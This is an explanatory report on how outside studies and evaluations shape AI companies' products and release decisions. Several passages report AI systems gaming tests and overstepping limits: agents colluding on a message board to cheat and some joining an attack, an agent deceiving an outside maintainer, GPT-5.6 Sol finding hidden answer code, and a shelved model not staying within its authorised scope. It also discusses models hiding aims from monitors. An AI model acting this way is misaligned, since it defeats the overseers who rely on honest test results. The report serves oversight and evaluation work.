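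OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The METR and Redwood team found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), the attack grew out of that effort, and some 700 agents joined it. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the team to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, and say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The team could not have judged whether earlier tests had produced similar behaviour, which is one reason the later embedded assessments matter.

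### Findings that could help an attacker

An information hazard is a true finding whose publication could help someone cause harm. For example, a biology study might show which step of a dangerous procedure most beginners fail and how a model helped some of them complete it.

For the laboratory trial with novices, the funders arranged a review before publication. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says that all results would go first to an independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts, whose review would determine whether and when they were published. The announcement doesn't name the board's members, but two of the funders, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, had seats on it. Through the Forum, the AI industry therefore had a say in the release of a study of its own products.

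Even a fully independent board could give the public a misleading picture. It has little reason to hold back a trial in which AI barely helps novices, but a trial that finds a large effect is more dangerous to publish. The board may therefore release reassuring results and keep alarming ones secret. The laboratory trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, and it's impossible to tell what the board would have done with a worse result.

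A funder can reduce this problem before anyone knows the results. It can register the study publicly, so outsiders notice if no paper follows, and let its representatives join the board's discussions but not vote. The board can have a deadline and options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as removing technical details or giving the full version only to people who need it. SecureBio similarly made the Virology Capabilities Test available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. If the board withholds a whole study, it should at least announce that the study exists and share the findings with the relevant government.

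Secrecy causes similar trouble in cybersecurity. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, which is reasonable. But Irregular didn't say how many incidents there had been. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". AISI, by contrast, named the models, counted their actions and said when it detected them, none of which would help an attacker much.

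### People who take part

Research on teenagers and chatbots can expose private conversations, upset participants or reveal that one of them is in danger. OpenAI requires applicants for its teen grants to explain how they will handle these risks:

- which institutional or independent ethics committee will review the study;
- how they will obtain informed consent, the teenager's own agreement in terms suited to their age (known as assent) and, where appropriate, a parent's consent;
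- how they will protect privacy and data, and whether they will collect sensitive information;
- how they will respond if a participant discloses harm or imminent risk;
- what expertise the team has in child development, clinical work or safeguarding.

The words "where appropriate" leave a difficult decision to the researchers and the ethics committee. Parents can usually judge whether a study suits their child, but a teenager who asks a chatbot about violence at home could be in more danger if a parent learns from a consent form what the study is about.

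The plan for handling disclosures needs the most detail. If a participant writes that she intends to hurt herself and the researchers download messages only once a week, they may not find out until it is too late to help. They need to decide in advance who reads the messages and how often, what counts as an emergency, and whom to call. They also need to tell participants before the study that they will break confidentiality in an emergency. If the study uses ChatGPT, OpenAI and the researchers might each assume that the other will respond, much as Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check the other's set-up.

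OpenAI also invites studies of whether its safeguards work. Testing one by switching it off for half the participants could hurt the teenagers who most need it. Researchers can instead add a new protection for one group and leave the existing ones in place for everyone, or use simulated users for the most dangerous conversations.

OpenAI's call asks applicants to describe the ethics process but doesn't say they must have approval before they receive money. OpenAI planned to choose projects by 13 November 2026, which leaves at most four and a half months for approval, recruitment and any early findings before the interim update is due. A funder can relieve this time pressure by paying for the ethics application first and starting the research timetable only after approval.

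An ethics committee protects the people who enrol in a study. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had never agreed to take part, so anyone planning a test with internet access should also consider which people outside the study the agent might interact with.

### Checks before a study starts

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary US government guidance, advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and to rehearse their response to an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the guidance calls for a risk assessment and leadership approval before testing starts or resumes. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, objects that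 the guidance does little for outside victims, who may wait months for disclosure.

Contracts should cover mistakes that are discovered later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that a client be able to find out, months afterwards, whether its own tests ran on a faulty configuration. The evaluator can answer only if it recorded the configuration of each run.

| Check before the start | Sign that someone skipped it |
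|---|---|
| Test the network connection from inside the sandbox | Everyone says the test is offline, but nobody has a record of checking |
| Compare fictional names with real websites before each run | The last comparison dates from when the evaluator designed the test |
| Solve the task within the permitted limits | Models fail repeatedly and start searching outside the target network |
| State the limits as instructions | The prompt describes the environment but sets no boundaries |
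| Rehearse the shutdown with the live monitor running | The team learns of a problem from a general security alert or a victim |
| Record each configuration and agree who will notify victims | The evaluator can't say which clients a fault affected |
| Appoint the information-hazard board and set its deadline | Members join after the funder has seen the results |
| Obtain ethics approval | Recruitment begins while the application is pending |
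| Name the person who will respond to distress, and their hours | Researchers find a disclosure weeks later, while analysing the data |
| Get written approval from a senior person at each organisation | Each organisation thought the other had approved the set-up |

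## Using findings to change a product

Once a study is finished and safe to publish, the company still has to act on it. Turning a finding into a changed product usually takes five steps, and the work can stop at any of them:

1. Someone with authority over the product takes responsibility for the finding. If the report goes only to the staff who manage grants, it may end up as a summary on the company's website.
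2. That person turns the finding into a target the company can measure. "Heavy users seem more dependent" gives an engineer nothing to fix. A limit on how often the model encourages test users to give up their friends does.
3. Engineers retrain the model, or designers change the product around it. The finding now has to compete with other priorities, since a chatbot that sends people back to their friends may lose some of their time.
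4. The company repeats the test on the changed product. It may be tempted to use an easier test, or one that measures something else.
5. The company publishes the result, including anything that got worse.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar cycle: define the harm, measure it, have outside experts check the definitions, change the model or product, and measure again. It doesn't mention an owner or a duty to publish, although OpenAI did publish results on emotional reliance on ChatGPT. That case has a fuller public record than most.

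### Two studies of emotional use

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of what happens when people engage emotionally with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's team analysed ordinary use and the MIT team ran a randomised trial. But four of the trial's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, and the two institutions obtained ethics approval together. Their joint announcement doesn't say who paid for the trial. Participants received $100 each for completing it, which alone came to about $98,000.

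Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automated classifiers for the usage analysis in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each one uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user seems lonely or whether ChatGPT used a pet name. The team ran them on more than 3 million conversations, which produced about 36 million classifications. The joint announcement describes this as an analysis of nearly 40 million "interactions", which a reader could easily mistake for the number of conversations. No human read the conversations, which protected users' privacy but meant the team couldn't look at flagged ones to check whether the classifiers were right.

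The analysis focused on people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English to it. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

OpenAI also received 4,076 responses to a survey. People who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations with it, but the team could compare only about 400 respondents this way. Responding was voluntary, and the survey appeared on the website when Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people the team most wanted to hear from.

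Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for three months. Most changed little, but some small groups became more emotional in their conversations and others less. The team couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement or a new relationship, had caused these changes.

### The four-week trial

The trial tested whether particular features of the chatbot affect people's wellbeing. The researchers recruited 2,539 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions: text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each participant a daily personal topic (such as a treasured memory), a daily practical topic (such as budgeting), or no set topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

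Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the study but also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so its results can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

In the first reports, people who used ChatGPT with either voice had less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those who used text, after adjusting for the time they spent with it. But participants decided how long to use the chatbot after they had received their version, so the adjustment undid some of the benefit of random assignment. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from the version or the topic. A product manager who had read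 the March announcement and steered lonely users towards voice would have acted on a benefit that the revised paper doesn't support.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. This is the finding most relevant to emotional reliance, but it is a correlation, and a fairly weak one. For example, Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in participants' social contact, so time spent accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Participants who had less social contact at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more. Heavy use might lead to isolation, result from it, or both.

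The lack of an effect from the versions still suggests that any average difference between them was small. With about 327 people per version, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. But it was too small to reveal much about rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and a random sample of 981 users would include one or two of them. The high dropout rate adds to the uncertainty because people upset by the chatbot may have left early.

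Later studies by other researchers have not settled whether chatbot use makes people lonelier or lonelier people use chatbots more. 404 Media describes a study in which researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. The same laboratory ran an experiment with new college students, in which texting a random stranger had a significant effect on loneliness but using a chatbot did not. This is some evidence that chatbots don't cure loneliness, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

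The March studies therefore gave OpenAI no obvious feature to remove. Participants who used the engaging voice, the feature most likely to be suspected of harm, ended up no worse off than the others. The studies did give OpenAI a reason to focus on a small group of heavy users, and classifiers for finding emotional conversations without anyone reading them.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

The table gives the main changes in 2025. The lawsuit is the one that Adam Raine's parents brought after his death.

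| Date | Change | What OpenAI credited | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | GPT-5 becomes the default model, with less emotional reliance than GPT-4o according to OpenAI | Improvements in the new model | The March studies |
| 2 September | Plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month | Expert input, on work already under way | The Raine lawsuit in August |
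| 3 October | Updated default model for conversations about distress, suicide and emotional reliance | More than 170 clinicians | The lawsuit and the September plan |
| 14 October | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Informal consultations earlier in the year | The lawsuit and the September plan |
| 27 October | Results of the update, and two new baseline tests for later models | The same clinicians, and "prior work" on emotional reliance | All of the above |

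The August claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had not yet built its dedicated test of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than with GPT-4o. When OpenAI later ran the test on the August version of GPT-5, the model passed only about half of the cases. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary conversations went wrong. Still, five months after the studies, OpenAI had released a new default model without the test that would have exposed the problem.

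OpenAI published its September plan soon after the lawsuit. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out 120 days of work, which the company said had already begun. OpenAI had consulted several people who later joined its expert council about parental controls, according to *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Their advice may well have shaped these controls, and the lawsuit may have determined when parents got them.

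OpenAI's account of the October update explains much more clearly what outside experts contributed. The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, some rated answers from different models, and others advised on the general approach. OpenAI used detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define good and bad behaviour in each kind of conversation and to train the model. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships or obligations. If a user says they would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people, the model should be warm but encourage contact with others.

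OpenAI says this guide builds on its prior work, which presumably includes the studies with MIT. It doesn't say which findings from those studies it used.

### How much better were the answers?

OpenAI evaluated the update by running automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject, estimating how often the model gave poor responses in live use, and asking clinicians to compare the new model's answers with those of older models. The scores for the first two subjects come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

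| Subject | Automated test passed, August to October | Fall in failures on that test | Fall in poor responses in live use | Fall in poor responses found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% to 97.6% | 95% | about 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% to 92.6% | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |

All three measures improved for every subject, so the update probably made ChatGPT's answers better. The size of the improvement is much less certain. On emotional reliance, nearly all the failures disappeared in the automated test, while the clinicians found a reduction of less than half.

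The choice of comparison model doesn't explain why the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse on emotional reliance than the August version of GPT-5 used in the automated test, so they should have found a larger improvement. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations or applied stricter standards. The automated grader also scored answers against the same policies that OpenAI had been training the model to follow. A model can learn to produce what such a grader rewards, such as a sentence recommending friends, without becoming much better at the rest of the conversation.

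Clinicians are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable in 71–77% of cases. A company that commissions this kind of review should publish the disagreements by type, because a dispute over tone matters less than one over whether to direct someone to emergency help.

The addendum also shows small losses. On a test of short factual questions, the updated model's accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These differences may be unimportant, but a team that retested only emotional reliance would have missed them.

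OpenAI's new tests measure the chatbot's answers, whereas researchers in the March studies asked people about their lives. The October results therefore don't show whether users became less dependent on ChatGPT or saw more of their friends. Answers are a reasonable target because engineers can change them directly and test them within hours. But a better answer is useful only if it affects what the user does next, and a heavy user might ignore repeated suggestions to call a friend. To check whether the new answers change behavior, OpenAI could repeat the trial with the new model, recruit mainly heavy users, and include a comparison group that receives the old answers or takes a break from the chatbot. The ethics committee might object to giving anyone answers that OpenAI now considers harmful, in which case the comparison group would have to take a break.

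OpenAI's most lasting change was probably adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Later teams will have to run these tests even if they have never heard of the MIT trial. However, OpenAI announced no pass mark with the tests, and the emotional reliance test may already need harder cases, given a score of 97.6%.

### Did the research cause the changes?

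The order of events proves little, because the studies and the lawsuit both came before the October update. Other evidence would be more convincing:

- A dated internal plan from before the lawsuit that cites the study, proposes the change and assigns it to someone. If the plan already had a budget and a deadline, the lawsuit can't have been its cause.
- A change that matches something the study found and that critics had not demanded. A general promise to take wellbeing seriously could have come from anywhere.
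- A decision that differs from the company's previous plan. If the engineers had already scheduled the change, the study may only have confirmed it.
- A comparison with similar companies. If competitors faced the same publicity but had no such study, and made the same change just as quickly, the study probably wasn't necessary.

OpenAI's account of what the clinicians did and how it built the update is good evidence that their work changed the product, although it is the company's own account. The evidence that the MIT studies did so is weaker. By October, OpenAI had introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which fit the finding that heavy users did worse. But OpenAI doesn't credit the studies for the reminders, and many other products have similar ones. The trial also didn't show that shorter sessions would help anyone, since it never assigned people to use ChatGPT for more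 or less time.

Based on the public record, research probably determined how OpenAI measured emotional reliance, and the lawsuit probably affected how fast the company acted. The conclusion about the lawsuit would no longer hold if an internal plan from the spring of 2025 turned out to include a deadline for the new tests.

A company can collect this evidence as it goes, with little effort. After receiving a study, the person responsible can write a reply within, say, two months, stating which findings the company accepts, which it rejects and why, and what it had already planned to do. The grant agreement can let the researchers publish the reply. Embedded assessors could later compare it with the changes the company made.

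### The Expert Council and adult content

A company can also ask for expert advice and then not follow it. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The company chose the council's eight members, who advise, ask questions and help define healthy use. Gülen (2025) reports that at about the same time, Sam Altman said the company had mitigated "serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT would begin to allow more adult content, including erotica.

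In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for this "adult mode". The Decoder, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the members unanimously opposed them. They argued that erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

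OpenAI had told the council that it intended to go ahead, so the members were commenting on a decision it had already made. The company continued to develop the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays the same report. The plan to limit the feature to text might reduce some risks, but it doesn't address the council's concern about dependence, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

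Evidence also supported the council's other concern. At one point, OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

OpenAI had reserved the right to make such decisions when it described the council's role in September 2025: "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make." This position is defensible, because eight specialists in mental health and technology have no special authority on how much freedom adults should have, and a company that had to obey every adviser would probably appoint less critical ones. But accountability requires reasons that other people can examine. OpenAI could have published the council's objections with its response and said what evidence would make it postpone the feature.

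OpenAI could also have turned both objections into measurable targets. For the first, it could have run its emotional reliance test on long erotic conversations and had clinicians grade the answers. For the second, it could have set the highest acceptable rate at which its age checks admit minors, and had an outside team try to get past them. The council could then have checked whether OpenAI met the targets, and OpenAI could have used the results to show that its advisers were wrong, if they were. A company that wants useful advice should also ask for it before announcing the product.

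### Letting Claude end a conversation

The cause is more explicit in the case of Anthropic's work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that matter morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by philosophers and AI researchers, urged companies to start assessing their models for signs of such interests. Anthropic has said that it supported an early project behind the report, and Kyle Fish, who co-wrote it, joined the company to work on the subject. Someone inside the company was therefore responsible for the findings, which is often not the case with outside research.

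In May 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4 included a welfare assessment by Anthropic's staff and another by Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare. Eleos interviewed the model about its preferences and possible experiences, but cautioned that a model's statements about itself are unreliable evidence, partly because models learn from human writing. In August, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer apps in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests.

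Anthropic said it had developed this feature mainly as part of its work on welfare, and cited its own pre-release tests, in which Claude had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks. Anthropic therefore linked the product change to an assessment, but an internal one. Its account doesn't establish that Eleos's interviews changed the decision, or that Anthropic would have acted differently without the report it had supported. The outside work may have mattered most by persuading Anthropic to run the tests at all.

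## Using findings in release decisions

A company can keep improving a product while customers use it, but it decides only once whether to release each model, often on a tight schedule. Outside evidence can affect that decision only if it arrives before the company has made up its mind.

### From early access to the system card

At OpenAI, outside evidence enters a release in six steps:

1. **Early access.** OpenAI gives outside testers a version of the model, sometimes one trained to answer any request. For GPT-5, SecureBio's results include such a version dated 26 July 2025, 12 days before the launch.
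2. **Tests.** Testers measure what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The version without safeguards set a new high score, while the version OpenAI planned to release refused the task.
3. **Comparison with a threshold.** OpenAI's staff use "indicators", which link test results to levels of risk. As OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and analyses the data further if a result reaches or approaches an indicator's threshold. The group then makes a judgement, in which the scores are only part of the evidence.
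4. **Safeguards.** If OpenAI treats the model as "High", its staff write an internal report on the safeguards, and the group decides whether they reduce the risk enough.
5. **Approval.** The group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee can require more safeguards or halt the release.
6. **System card.** OpenAI publishes a summary of the tests and its decision.

None of the outside testers can block a release, but they can warn the company and, if their contract allows it, the public. OpenAI may not even have to consult them. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compares the company's two safety documents. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations, but the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI can be penalised under Californian law for breaking, says only that the company "may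 solicit and obtain input".

Early access can also come too late. METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 for dangers such as sabotaging AI research or copying itself without permission, and judged all of them unlikely. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes METR's warning that if the evaluation had revealed a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can cause harm before launch if it is used internally or stolen. METR partly made up for the delay by considering whether its conclusions would also hold for a somewhat stronger model. It thought they would, as long as the next improvement was no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. A late test that also covers somewhat stronger models can at least inform decisions about the next release.

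### The gpt-oss review

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method.

The reviewers received a draft paper, details of the training data, and a chance to question the researchers. According to METR (2025), recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model. It also excluded some dangers from the review, such as a biology start-up retraining the model for its own work and publishing a version that others could misuse.

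OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's, while METR's table adds up to eight, probably because METR considered one of them only partly addressed. The counts of urgent recommendations are harder to reconcile, because METR marked six as urgent, which leaves six for the other reviewers, who made only five recommendations in total. A numbered public list would have let readers check what happened to each recommendation.

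The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a "High" rating might depend on this one test. METR asked for more checks on it, and OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, so that a low score would be less likely to be due to a lack of practice.

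Finally, OpenAI added a similar 156-question test based on procedures that are not available online. Every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 human experts. This strengthened the evidence that gpt-oss was below the threshold.

OpenAI explained why it declined three urgent recommendations in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025):

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
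|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best | OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to set thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test gave information that no other test did, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
| Measure how far an open model could help where a closed one refuses | Closed models rarely refused the harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, so the comparison would show little |

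The third reason is the weakest. A closed model that helps with a harmless task may still refuse a dangerous one, and an attacker would want an open model for the task the closed model refuses. OpenAI was right that its existing tests couldn't measure this, but that was a reason to look for a better test.

METR's most important request was clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share those thresholds. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model's abilities but not whether the results fell below OpenAI's limit. METR suggests that developers show outside reviewers the current thresholds before any test that uses them. A company could then revise a threshold when a new test appears, but not after seeing the score.

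SecureBio also tested the retrained model, which generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available at the time, but worse than o3. This could have been an argument against release, since gpt-oss might have given attackers a better model than they already had. OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with two newer open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and found them about as capable in biology. This supports OpenAI's conclusion, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and may have underestimated its competitors' models, because in at least one test it gave them neither web access nor dangerous extra training.

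The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was not "High" in either subject. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these results contributed to the decision to release the models. The reviewers improved the evidence, but there is no public sign that they changed the decision. METR had tried to compare part of the draft with the published version, which would have helped readers see the effect of its review, but OpenAI had METR remove the comparison as confidential.

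### Biology experts and the "High" rating

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. According to the system card, seven experts in biological safety and security each spent three to five hours with a version that would answer any request. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on average.

They found the agent nearly as good as a specialist at answering questions about biology, but less reliable at tasks with many steps, such as using biological design software. They thought graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience would benefit most. Beginners would still lack practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with some experience.

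The average of 7.7 is hard to use in a decision. OpenAI didn't say what score would have led it to act, or how the same experts would have scored an earlier model. With only seven experts, a single score of 1 instead of 8 would have lowered the average by a full point. The experts' explanations are more useful because they show who might benefit and what would still stop them.

SecureBio's tests did compare the agent with o3. On ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so even an equally capable model would probably have done better on them. On the hardest virology questions, which SecureBio had chosen in the same way, the agent did no better than o3. Its scores on two other tests fell below o3's when the product's behaviour apparently changed during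 testing.

Another firm, Signature Science, had experts try to design new biological threats with the agent. They found it could summarise published research but gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

OpenAI treated the agent as "High" and added safeguards, including automatic checks on every conversation and bans for users who sought help with weapons. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but cited a small improvement over earlier models that were already close to the threshold. The expert scores were consistent with that decision, but OpenAI did not say how much they influenced it.

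For GPT-5, OpenAI says it ran a similar expert panel and reported the exercise in the system card. But the card's list of biology evaluations doesn't include a panel like the one for ChatGPT Agent. It does give SecureBio's test results:

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
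| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

GPT-5 did not clearly outperform o3 on these tests, and OpenAI had not rated o3 "High". OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" anyway, mainly to prepare for later versions that might be more dangerous. Outside scores alone would not have required this caution, so the decision counts against the suspicion that companies use outside tests only to justify weaker safeguards.

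Specialists had a clearer influence on which dangers the safeguards covered. OpenAI's threshold concerned novices making or obtaining known biological threats. While working with SecureBio and others to determine how an attack might happen, experts also identified the danger that a model might help trained biologists create or modify such threats. OpenAI says it addressed this danger too before launching ChatGPT Agent.

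### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a written argument about how much risk its models pose. One section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this section and raised four main objections:

- Anthropic relied on a survey of how people used the model, but the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was poor.
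- Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give accurate answers to this kind of survey.
- AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate it completely, and this could also contribute to a catastrophe.
- Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

The miscount may have been an honest mistake, but it made the model look safer, and a single answer can matter in a small survey.

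METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Anthropic could accurately say that METR agreed with its conclusion, but readers would be wrong to take this as approval of Anthropic's argument.

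METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published an updated review that covered the expected changes. It also published its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and recommended that readers use the original for that reason. Publishing both is good practice, because readers who saw only the updated review might have thought that Anthropic's first version was sound.

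An earlier report changed substantially in response to criticism. A draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, while the final version listed nine and three. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than the totals suggest. METR and Anthropic still disagreed on the main point, whether Claude Opus 4 could pursue harmful aims without revealing them in its written reasoning. METR thought this was possible but unlikely.

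Both reviews came after Anthropic had released the models, so they could affect only later release decisions. Anthropic argued in the 2025 report that its conclusion would also apply to similar future models, and METR agreed. Anthropic would need a new argument for a more capable model, and METR's objections show which evidence it would have to improve.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. For example, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

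| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, the estimates range from less than two days of work to almost seven weeks. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years.

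METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding an answer instead of working it out. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

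METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on evidence from the company whose model METR was assessing. An outside assessor that relies on such evidence should say so prominently, as METR did.

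A company that gets such a result should not choose the most convenient number. It could repair the tasks and repeat the test, limit access to the model until it has a better measurement, or treat the model as if it had reached the threshold, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. It should decide which of these it will do before testing starts.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour such as cheating and shared details of it, because this suggested that the company would notice more serious problems. But METR warned that if a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might have learned to avoid detection. A company that released models whenever the number of incidents fell could therefore reward models for hiding misbehaviour.

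### Two delays and a shelved model

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. It is a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee had often delayed a model simply by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted.

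Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has used its power to delay releases. However, the public does not know which models it delayed, when or why, and so cannot tell whether outside findings played a part. OpenAI could answer this without revealing secrets by publishing how long each delay lasted and whether the evidence came from staff, outside testers or both.

The committee is also only partly independent of the company. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the company's board. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the committee had its own staff. Without staff, it would struggle to check the company's claims before a launch. Reports from outside testers could be particularly useful if the committee received them in full and in time.

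The clearest public example of a safety result stopping a release is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

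OpenAI's own staff could watch the model during training and daily use, which few outsiders except embedded assessors can do. After an internal finding, outsiders could still check that the company had fixed the problem before trying again.

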